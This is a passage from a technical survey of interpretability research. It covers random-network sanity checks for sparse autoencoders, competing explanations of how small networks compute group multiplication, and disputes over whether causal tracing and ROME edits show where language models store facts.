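- the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's vector, as a control that should produce no interpretable features

They trained the autoencoders on 100 million tokens of web text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, with 32 features active at a time. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then labelled and scored 100 random features from each autoencoder.

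On the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed close to chance. Repeating some of the experiments with ten times as much training text gave similar results. The match was looser in the smallest models, where random networks scored lower. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues had found that the scores separated trained from random networks well in a one-layer transformer.

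The noise control suggests why a random network can score so well. A random network starts from the same vector each time the word "trainers" appears and applies the same random weights, so the word leaves a consistent trace in the activations. The autoencoder can learn a feature for that trace, and a label that mentions the word will predict the feature accurately. Fresh noise removes this consistency. Heap and colleagues found features for "trainers", "papers" and "Fest" in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model. A feature in the eighth layer of the trained model had a broader label, covering economic concepts, development and business.

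To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. In random networks, labels also tended to become less accurate as the spread grew. Some features of the trained network had both a wide spread and an accurate label, as one would expect of a learned concept.

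The result means that a high average score for labels is not evidence of learned computation. When a paper reports only the average, the labelled features may just be detecting individual words. The result does not imply that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that reading.

Comparing curves by eye leaves open how large a difference should count. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the control into a significance test. Researchers run the same analysis on the trained network and on *B* random ones, then calculate

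*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough for a *p*-value just below 0.05 if the trained network beats them all. The paper demonstrates the test with 100 random versions of BERT and with probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to predict a label from a network's activations. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they didn't score significantly higher than probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech scored significantly higher only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already available from the token vectors.

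The paper calls this test a low bar and recommends adding others, such as re-initialising a single block of the network, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained model. Re-initialising one block helps isolate what training added to that block.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random. In the "frozen decoder" version, the features' directions are random and never change, though the autoencoder still learns when to activate each one. In the "frozen encoder" version, random weights determine what each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder. The "soft-frozen decoder" version lets each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or higher.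 (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

According to Korznikov and colleagues, these baselines match fully trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for the accuracy of labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding concepts and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The figures for the separate baselines are less uniform. The following averages come from three runs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features:

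| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Finding a concept | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

"Finding a concept" measures how accurately the single best feature detects a concept such as sentiment or a programming language, where guessing would score 0.50. "Causal editing" measures whether swapping feature values can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

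The headline figures of 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. Across two models and three layers, the trained autoencoder explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better at finding concepts in 21 of them and at causal editing in 20. So "match" overstates the result, although the gaps in finding concepts are surprisingly small for features with random directions. With so many features to choose from, some will correlate with any concept by luck.

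The soft-frozen version scores best of the three on labelling and editing, but it is also the least random. A vector can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given true feature, but 0.6 may be enough for a good score. Raising the required similarity to the starting point to 0.95 lowered the causal editing score only to 0.68, though this still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a learned direction.

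The frozen encoder result is harder to dismiss. Random weights determine what the encoder's features respond to, yet about 30 per cent of the features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and say that a new design that clearly beats the baselines would have better evidence behind it.

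### Which parts of the labels held up

Researchers have better causal evidence for sparse features than for BERT's neurons, because they have intervened on some of the features. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that is active on apostrophes, the model's score for "s" as the next token fell more than its score for any other token. They also found that, on the name-completion task, patching a small number of sparse features moved the output closer to the intended answer than patching the same number of directions from a standard statistical method. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. These results cover one task and a few features that the researchers chose, so they show only that some sparse features matter.

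To support a claim about a feature's role, researchers need to test whether its label predicts what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues strengthened single features in Gemma 2 9B and measured how well a label accounted for the text that followed. Features from a trained autoencoder scored higher than random ones, especially under strong interventions. One feature made the model produce words related to reputation, although the passages that activated it had no simple description. This method tests individual labels more directly than the causal editing test, which learns which features to swap and can therefore succeed by combining many features that mean little individually.

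A label's scope depends heavily on which examples the labeller reads. Paulo and colleagues compared labels based only on the strongest activations with those based on a random sample of all activations. They scored labels for more than 500 features, testing each on 100 passages that activated the feature, drawn evenly from weak to strong, and 100 that did not. Labels from top examples were concise and good at excluding passages that did not activate the feature, but they missed many weaker activations and were less accurate overall. Labels from the wider sample covered more but were sometimes too vague to be useful. A study that uses top examples both to write and to score its labels would not detect the missed weaker activations.

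The choice of text still matters, as it did for BERT. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, about 15 per cent of features never activated on a 10-million-token sample of web text, compared with 1 per cent on text closer to the autoencoder's training data. Average label scores changed little when Paulo and colleagues switched datasets, which is reassuring, but writing each label from one dataset and scoring it on another would be a stricter test.

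Uniqueness has the weakest support. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 43 per cent. On real activations, frozen versions of that fourth design were again competitive with the trained one. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a network's activations well even when most of its features are not the ones that produced them.

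## How small networks learn to multiply group elements

The label on neuron 221 was wrong partly because nobody can test every sentence BERT might read. A network that multiplies the elements of a small mathematical group has so few possible inputs that researchers can test them all, which eliminates sampling error. Even so, three teams studied almost the same small network in 2023 and 2024 and gave three different accounts of how it works.

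### Groups, cosets and representations

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into another element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7.

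The permutations of *n* objects, which are the ways of rearranging them, form a group called S*n*. Multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other, with *b* first in the product *ab*. The order usually matters, unlike in addition. S3 has six elements and S5 has 120, so the multiplication table of S5 has 14,400 entries.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, and multiplying all its elements by one fixed element gives a coset. In S3, the two permutations that leave the first object in place form a subgroup. Multiplying from one side gives cosets that sort the six permutations into three pairs, by whether they send the first object to position 1, 2 or 3. Multiplying from the other side sorts them by which object ends up in position 1.

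A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. The rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle rearrange its corners in all six possible ways, so their 2 × 2 matrices represent S3. This is called the standard representation. The sign representation uses a single number, +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. Both are irreducible, meaning they don't break up into smaller representations. S5 has seven irreducible representations. The character of an element is the sum of the diagonal entries of its matrix, and is largest for the identity.

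### From clock arithmetic to matrices

The network in question has one hidden layer. Leaving out a bias term, its score for a possible answer *c* is

score(*c*) = Σ *u*(*c*) × ReLU(*l*(*a*) + *r*(*b*))

where the sum runs over the neurons. Each neuron looks up one number for *a* and one for *b*, adds them, replaces a negative total with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight for *c*. The answer with the highest score wins. During training, the network sees only part of the multiplication table. It memorises that part quickly and gets the rest right only much later, a delay that researchers call grokking.

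*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) built on an account by Nanda and colleagues (2023) of how a network adds numbers modulo 113. In that account, the network stores cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*) for each number *a*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. The hidden layer combines the values for *a* and *b* into cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), and the score for each possible answer *c* contains cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The network uses several values of *k*, and for each one this cosine is largest when *c* is the correct sum.

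These cosines and sines are the entries of rotation matrices, and rotation matrices represent the group. Chughtai and his co-authors saw that the same procedure would work for any finite group if the network used other representations. They called it group composition via representations:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(*ab*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, multiply by the matrix of its inverse and add up the diagonal entries, which gives the character of *abc*⁻¹.

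If *c* is the right answer, *abc*⁻¹ is the identity and the character is largest. For rotation matrices the character is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the account of modular addition is a special case.

The team first examined one network trained on S5 and offered four kinds of evidence:

- The characters of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and removing the rest did no harm.
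- The same two representations accounted for nearly all of the variance in the input weights and about 94 per cent of it in the output weights.
- The 128 neurons split into 7 that used the sign representation, 119 that used the standard one, and 2 that never fired. The team could recover the matrix ρ(*ab*) from their activity almost exactly.
- Removing the part of the activity that varied with the standard ρ(*ab*) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

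Chughtai and colleagues then repeated the analysis on seven groups and two network designs, with four random seeds for each combination. The representations the networks used explained at least 93 per cent of the variance in input and output weights for every group. In a further 50 runs on S5, the networks differed in which representations they used and how many. The researchers concluded that the general algorithm was universal but the particular circuits were not.

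This study was careful by the standards of the earlier sections. It covered every input, used many seeds and ran ablations in both directions. Its weak point was step 2. In the neurons that used the standard representation, ρ(*ab*) explained only 11 per cent of the variance, while ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) taken separately explained 77 per cent. The ablations showed that the network needed the 11 per cent. The team worked out how ReLU could produce the product for one-dimensional representations, where the matrices are single numbers, but not for higher-dimensional ones.

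### A second account from the same network

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, training 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. They too saw the weights concentrate on particular representations. But when they plotted the values one neuron had stored for the 120 permutations in S5, the values fell into a few narrow clusters. The neuron gave almost the same value to every permutation in the same coset of a 20-element subgroup.

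They then compared every neuron with all 156 subgroups of S5, or all 1,455 of S6, and computed the ratio of the variance of its values within cosets to their overall variance. The ratio was below 1 for more than 99.2 per cent of neurons, and below one in a million for most of those. A search over 156 subgroups will find some loose fits by chance, but chance doesn't explain fits this close.

S3 is small enough to show how a network can use cosets to multiply. The product *ab* moves the object in position 1 to position 3 exactly when *b* moves it to the position whose contents *a* then moves to position 3. A neuron can check whether these two positions match by subtraction. For example, positions 1, 2 and 3 can have the values −1, 0 and 1. Then *l*(*a*) is the value of the position whose contents *a* moves to position 3, and *r*(*b*) is minus the value of the position where *b* puts the object.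 The sum *l*(*a*) + *r*(*b*) is zero exactly when the positions match.

ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so this neuron does not respond to some mismatches. A second neuron with both signs reversed responds to those, and together the two give the size of the mismatch. The output weights then subtract that amount from the score of every answer that moves the object in position 1 to position 3.

There are nine questions of this kind in S3, one for each starting and finishing position. Suppose *a* swaps positions 1 and 2 and *b* swaps positions 2 and 3. The correct product moves the object in position 1 to 2, the one in 2 to 3, and the one in 3 to 1. Each candidate answer makes three of the nine possible moves and collects the three corresponding penalties:

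| Candidate answer | Penalties for its moves from positions 1, 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything in place | 1 + 2 + 1 | 4 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 1 + 0 + 1 | 2 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 2 + 2 + 0 | 4 |
| 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 1 | 2 + 1 + 1 | 4 |

The correct product is the only candidate without a penalty, and no step multiplies two matrices. Each number a neuron stored for *b* depended only on where *b* puts one object, so it was the same for all permutations in a coset. On S5, the same method needs 25 questions. Networks also used other subgroups, but when one subgroup dominated, it was usually one that keeps a single object in place.

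### Why both accounts fit the same numbers

Imagine a simpler version of the coset method that gives an answer one point for each object it puts in the same place as *ab* does. In S3, the points line up with the character of the standard representation as follows:

| How *c* differs from *ab* | Objects in the same place | Standard character of *abc*⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3 | 2 |
| By one swap | 1 | 0 |
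| By a cycle of all three | 0 | −1 |

The count equals the character plus one in S5 and every other S*n*. Adding one to every score changes neither the ranking nor the network's probabilities. A network that counts shared cosets will therefore produce scores that correlate with the character, even if it never multiplies two matrices. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this connection for subgroups that meet certain conditions.

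The rest of the original evidence is ambiguous for similar reasons. A list of numbers that depends only on where a permutation puts one object, and that averages to zero, is a combination of entries from the standard representation's matrices. Coset neurons will therefore look like a table of those matrices, and removing the standard representation from the network will also remove the coset information. The recovery of ρ(*ab*) also fits both accounts. In the S3 example, the nine yes-or-no answers, written as a grid of ones and zeros, form a matrix for *ab* that contains the standard representation. The network could therefore contain ρ(*ab*) without multiplying ρ(*a*) by ρ(*b*).

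Apart from the sign representation, Stander's team found no evidence that the network stored representation matrices or multiplied them. They also found that the output weights of neurons that tested for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with about zero for neurons that tested for different cosets of the same type. The first account does not predict this difference.

### Interventions that a different mechanism also passes

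Stander's team wrote that they became confident in the coset account only after experiments on the 128 S5 networks. They altered each network in ways that should either break the coset mechanism or leave it intact, and the results matched their predictions.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments on 128 networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are the identity and the whole group, so these networks cannot be using the coset method.

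| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the stored values for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

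Every change had an effect in the same direction on both groups. The modulo-53 networks were trained less and started with a higher loss, so the effect sizes are not comparable. The experiments could have ruled out some wrong accounts, but their results are weak evidence for the coset account in particular.

Stander's team found that replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss. They thought this was strange and counted it against the representation account. Wu and colleagues explain it by noting that ReLU(*x*) equals half of *x* plus half of |*x*|. In their account of the circuit, the *x* parts cancel across neurons, so the replacement roughly doubles the scores. A network that already gives the right answer becomes more confident in it, and its loss falls.

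### Grading an explanation by what it can prove

Wu's team wanted a test on which more complete explanations would score higher. They used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which turns an explanation of a network into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some figure. Running every input proves the exact accuracy, but this is slow and requires no understanding. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation. The proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves open, so gaps lower the guaranteed accuracy.

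An explanation can therefore be judged by how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true accuracy and how little computation the proof needs. Gross and colleagues tested this on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Running every input gave an average guarantee of 99.92 per cent accuracy. A proof that used part of the mechanism guaranteed 95.31 per cent with roughly four million times less arithmetic. Shorter proofs relied on more of the explanation but gave weaker guarantees, partly because small unexplained errors add up when each must be given its worst-case value.

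For the group networks, the proof works in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's score is ahead of the runner-up in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must get all of these right.

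A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because step 3 compares the idealised network with the real one. Wu's team generated several versions of the explanation for each network and kept the one with the best result. This would inflate an ordinary measure of fit, but the comparison in step 3 keeps the guarantee valid.

Wu's team tested a third account, which combines the first two. In the S3 example, all nine questions used the same three position values, −1, 0 and 1. The coset account does not require this, and if each question used its own values, a wrong answer could get a small penalty on one input and a large one on another. The team found that in many trained networks the questions do share values, and that these values have a geometric meaning. The standard representation moves the corners of a triangle, and −1, 0 and 1 are the positions of those corners along a line parallel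 to one side. For S5, the triangle becomes a figure with five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions.

If every neuron measures along the same line and the network covers every pair of corners, the lead of the right answer is the same for all 14,400 inputs. Step 2 then takes a single run of the idealised network. The team applied the method to 100 networks trained on S5:

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
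|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | Not given |
| Combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent, but it was at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks and zero for about half. In many of the failures, the team found that the neurons measured along different lines or that some pairs of corners were missing. Excluding the 45 networks with one or both faults raises the average guarantee to 91.7 per cent. The team looked for these faults after seeing which proofs had failed, so 50.4 per cent is the fairer summary of how much they can explain. The same faults affected 48 per cent of networks trained on S4 and 78 per cent of those trained on A5, the group of even permutations of five objects.

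The zero is weaker evidence against the coset account than it seems. The account doesn't specify which values the cosets should have or what most of the output weights should be, and it omits the bias term, so Wu's team had to assume the worst about these gaps in their proof. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been harsher than necessary, and they treat a good guarantee as strong evidence for an explanation but a poor one as only weak evidence against it. They describe no proof based on the representation account alone, and they object that it treats the ReLU step as a black box.

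They conclude that both earlier teams found something real about individual neurons but did not explain how the neurons work together. In every network they examined, each neuron's weights came from a single representation, and its stored values were constant on cosets. They prove that a list of stored values with both properties must have the geometric form described in their own account.

The combined account also explains why networks in the first study learned the standard four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than the other four-dimensional one. The smallest set of corners has 5 members for the standard representation and 10 for the other. A full circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of corners, so it takes 25 of the 128 available neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

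### What the 2026 results restore

Stander's team could not explain why each coset circuit settled on a single representation, and they doubted that the representation was related to what the circuit was doing. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron towards one irreducible representation (and its complex conjugate, if that is different) from almost any random starting point, so the pattern was not peculiar to the networks Stander's team trained.

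The theorem also shows that each neuron uses only one number from each input's matrix, as Wu's team had already observed in trained networks. This fits the combined account better than the original picture, in which the network stores a table of complete matrices.

The theorem does not support the claim that ReLU networks multiply matrices. He and colleagues assume that the network trains on the complete table, starts with very small scores and squares each sum instead of applying ReLU. Squaring *l* + *r* produces the term 2*lr*, which contains the product of the two inputs' values. The dispute was about how a ReLU network computes the answer without that term. Their proof of perfect accuracy also covers only groups in which order doesn't matter, which excludes S5, although their experiments suggest that the result holds more widely.

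In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) provide the strongest causal evidence that representations matter. They used only the multiplication table to calculate which 16 of the 120 input dimensions a network trained on S5 would need, although two options tied. Confining the network to those dimensions cut the median time to generalise from 64,050 training steps to 150. When they left it only the sign representation, its accuracy over the whole table could not exceed 1 in 60, because that representation only distinguishes odd permutations from even ones.

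This experiment supports the claim about cause, but it can't show whether the network uses matrices or cosets. The 16 dimensions of the standard representation are also the ones a network needs to record where each permutation puts each object, so confining a network to them should help whichever method it uses.

### The test that was missing

The first account was right about the cause and held up well on scope, since the link it found between neurons and single representations reappeared in other teams' networks and is now supported by a proof. It was wrong about the role, because its evidence for matrix multiplication consisted of correlations and ablation results that another mechanism would also produce. More seeds, more groups or a larger share of explained variance would not have exposed the problem, because the quantities the team measured would agree under both accounts.

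A histogram of one neuron's stored values exposed the difference between the two accounts. The coset account predicts a handful of spikes, while the representation account allows values spread over all 120 permutations. The plot is simple to make, but nobody had a reason to look for spikes until there was a second account. The comparison was possible because Chughtai's team had released their code and described their setup fully enough for others to rebuild it.

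Stander's team repeated a milder form of the mistake by using interventions they had not tested on a network where the coset account was false. The modulo-53 control serves the same purpose as the random-network control for saliency maps. Researchers can run such a control without knowing the correct mechanism if they can find or build a network that must work differently. That is harder in language models, where several circuits can fit the same behaviour and there is no list of subgroups to search.

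## Where a language model stores a fact

The networks in the previous section were small enough to test on every input. Researchers can't do that with a language model, but they can average over many prompts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used 1,000 facts to study where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, stores factual knowledge. Their sample was large enough to make the average pattern reliable, and other teams have since found it in other models, but one of the main conclusions they drew from it failed.

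### Tracing one fact

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the token vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
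3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. Let the model finish its calculation and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

Repeating step 3 for every token and layer produces a map. Two quantities summarise it:

total effect = *P*(clean) − *P*(noisy)

indirect effect = *P*(restored) − *P*(noisy)

On the 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 per cent, a total effect of 18.6 points. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15, brought back 8.7 points on average. Meng and colleagues had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt in the last layers, where the model is about to answer, but had not expected them at this earlier site.

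To find the components responsible, the team restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring one layer's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The best MLP window was centred on layer 17. When the team then held the MLPs at that token to their noisy values, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, which suggests that the answer depends on how the middle MLPs process the subject's name.

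Some examples differ from the average. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame". The average pattern held under several changes to the noise, but in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the MLP peak almost disappeared when swapped words replaced the noise.

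### From "restoring here helps" to "the fact is stored here"

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers recognise a subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They tested the idea by editing facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the matrix *W* that produces one MLP layer's output:

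*W*′ = *W* + *ab*ᵀ, chosen so that *W*′*k* = *v*

Here *k* is the vector that represents the subject inside the layer, averaged over several contexts, and *v* is an output that makes the model give the new answer. The method finds *v* by optimisation, then picks *a* and *b* to disturb other memories as little as possible.

The edits worked well. On 7,500 false facts, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one 100 per cent of the time on the original prompt and 96.4 per cent on rewordings. For similar subjects, the correct answer was still more probable 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 40.4 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. When the team tried different layers and tokens, edits made at the last subject token in the middle layers, close to the peak in the tracing map, generalised best. The team concluded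 that they had an understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*".

Neither experiment directly measures where a fact is stored. A restored activation carries everything the model has computed about the subject so far, including its identity, so recovery shows that useful information passes through that point. A successful edit shows that later layers can use a new answer inserted at a layer, because the method optimises *v* for that effect, but the old answer could have come from somewhere else.

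### Editing works where tracing finds little

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the link in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and applied ROME at the same layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

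rewrite score = (*P*(after) − *P*(before)) / (1 − *P*(before))

If tracing shows where to edit, a fact with a strong tracing effect at some layer should be easier to edit there. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The team then used regression to compare two predictors of the rewrite score:

| Predictor | Variance explained |
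|---|---|
| Which layer the team edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7 per cent is probably due mainly to the weaker edits at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. That left much of the variance unexplained, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most on an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, where the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise on the subject. The main result also held on GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset and with other measures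 of success.

Meng and colleagues compared averages, which can agree even when tracing and editing results are unrelated for individual facts. Suppose tracing points to layer 3 for one fact and layer 17 for another, but both are easiest to edit at layer 6. Over many such facts, the average tracing effects and editing scores could both peak in the middle layers, yet tracing a given fact would not show where to edit it. Tracing 100,000 facts would make the tracing average more precise but would not reveal this. Hase and colleagues used fewer facts but measured both tracing and editing on each one.

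Their result shows that we can't infer the best place to edit from a tracing map. It also removes the main support for the storage claim, since edits succeed at layers where tracing finds little. Meng's team had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, which would explain why edits succeed across those layers, but edits also worked outside that range.

The causal part of the claim held up. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, and that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. They think tracing shows where information travels, which is a different question from where to intervene when editing. They thank Meng and Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions, but Meng's team does not appear to have published a separate reply.

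### Switching on a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) proposes an explanation for how an edit can work at a layer that doesn't store the fact. The explanation starts from a problem with patching one direction of an activation instead of the whole activation.

Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates. The first differs between prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is zero on both prompts, but later parts do use it, and a positive value would push the answer towards "Rome". Other components produce the model's normal answer.

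| Activation | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | −1 | 0 |
| Colosseum | 1 | 0 |
| Eiffel Tower, with the whole Colosseum activation copied in | 1 | 0 |
| Eiffel Tower, with only the diagonal direction copied in | 0 | 1 |

Copying the whole activation changes only the coordinate that nothing reads, so the output stays the same. Now take the diagonal direction *d* = (1, 1)/√2. Patching along *d* adds the difference between the two activations, measured along *d*:

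patched = (−1, 0) + √2 × *d* = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, a value that neither prompt produces, and the model's output shifts towards "Rome". The diagonal combines a disconnected direction, which differs between the prompts, with a dormant one, which can change the output. A researcher who saw only the result might conclude that the component stores the city.

MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons feed 768 outputs, so the output matrix discards at least 2,304 dimensions.

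Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as intended. They trained directions in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL to replace the answer for one fact with the answer for another. Patching these directions had a strong effect, but it disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that the output matrix discards. Patching the entire MLP activation had a negligible effect. They also showed the illusion in a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name.

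A ROME edit resembles such a patch because it also reads along one direction and writes along another. For any activation *x*, it adds (*b* · *x*)*a* to the layer's output. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME edits by intervening on a single direction. When they removed the discarded part of that direction, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore use variation that a layer normally ignores to produce an output that the layer normally doesn't, whether or not the layer stored the fact, so the edit's success isn't evidence of where the fact was stored. They acknowledge that this use of ignored variation isn't a fault in an edit, which is supposed to change the model.

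### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose team includes the developers of distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test for an illusion can wrongly flag a good explanation. Their example is Makelov's own toy network, which has three hidden units with the values *x*, 0 and *x*. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns *x*. The third unit carries the signal, and patching it from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. If the part of this direction that has no effect on the output is removed, patching raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the original increase. The test therefore flags a direction that everyone agrees is right.

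That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length, whereas Makelov's patching formula uses directions of length one. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling to length one would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network it removes the drop, and both the correct and the misleading direction give an output of 5. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the correct direction does. Either way, the test fails to identify the misleading direction, so the objection is still right, though its arithmetic needs correcting. The test fails partly because the network has a single output. An MLP layer has hundreds, so the test can be more informative there.

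Wu and colleagues also argue that even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part, because activations vary in whatever ways the inputs cause, and some of this variation will fall in directions that the next step discards. They agree that the phenomenon is common in MLP layers, but say that real examples would be evidence of hidden causal structure.

Wu and colleagues' remaining objections concern the experiments. On the name task, the suspect direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a null result. Makelov's team had emphasised a different measure, a 46.7 per cent cut in the model's preference for the right name. Wu and colleagues point out that a fall in probability from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent would count as a cut of about 50 per cent. This is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2 small favoured the right name by about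 33 to 1 on average, so the cut was substantial. Wu and colleagues also object to inferring causes from how activations are distributed. Makelov's case rests mainly on interventions, so this objection weakens it less.

The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov's team trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, by any route, and probably wouldn't work for other facts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about directions trained on many examples and tested on held-out ones. It still shows that being able to change an answer by intervening at a layer is poor evidence that the layer supplies the answer. The comparison with ROME doesn't depend on those trained directions.

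The two teams disagree more about terminology than about what happens inside the network. An intervention can exploit a dormant pathway, whether or not it counts as hidden structure, but this does not show where the model gets its answer when nobody intervenes.

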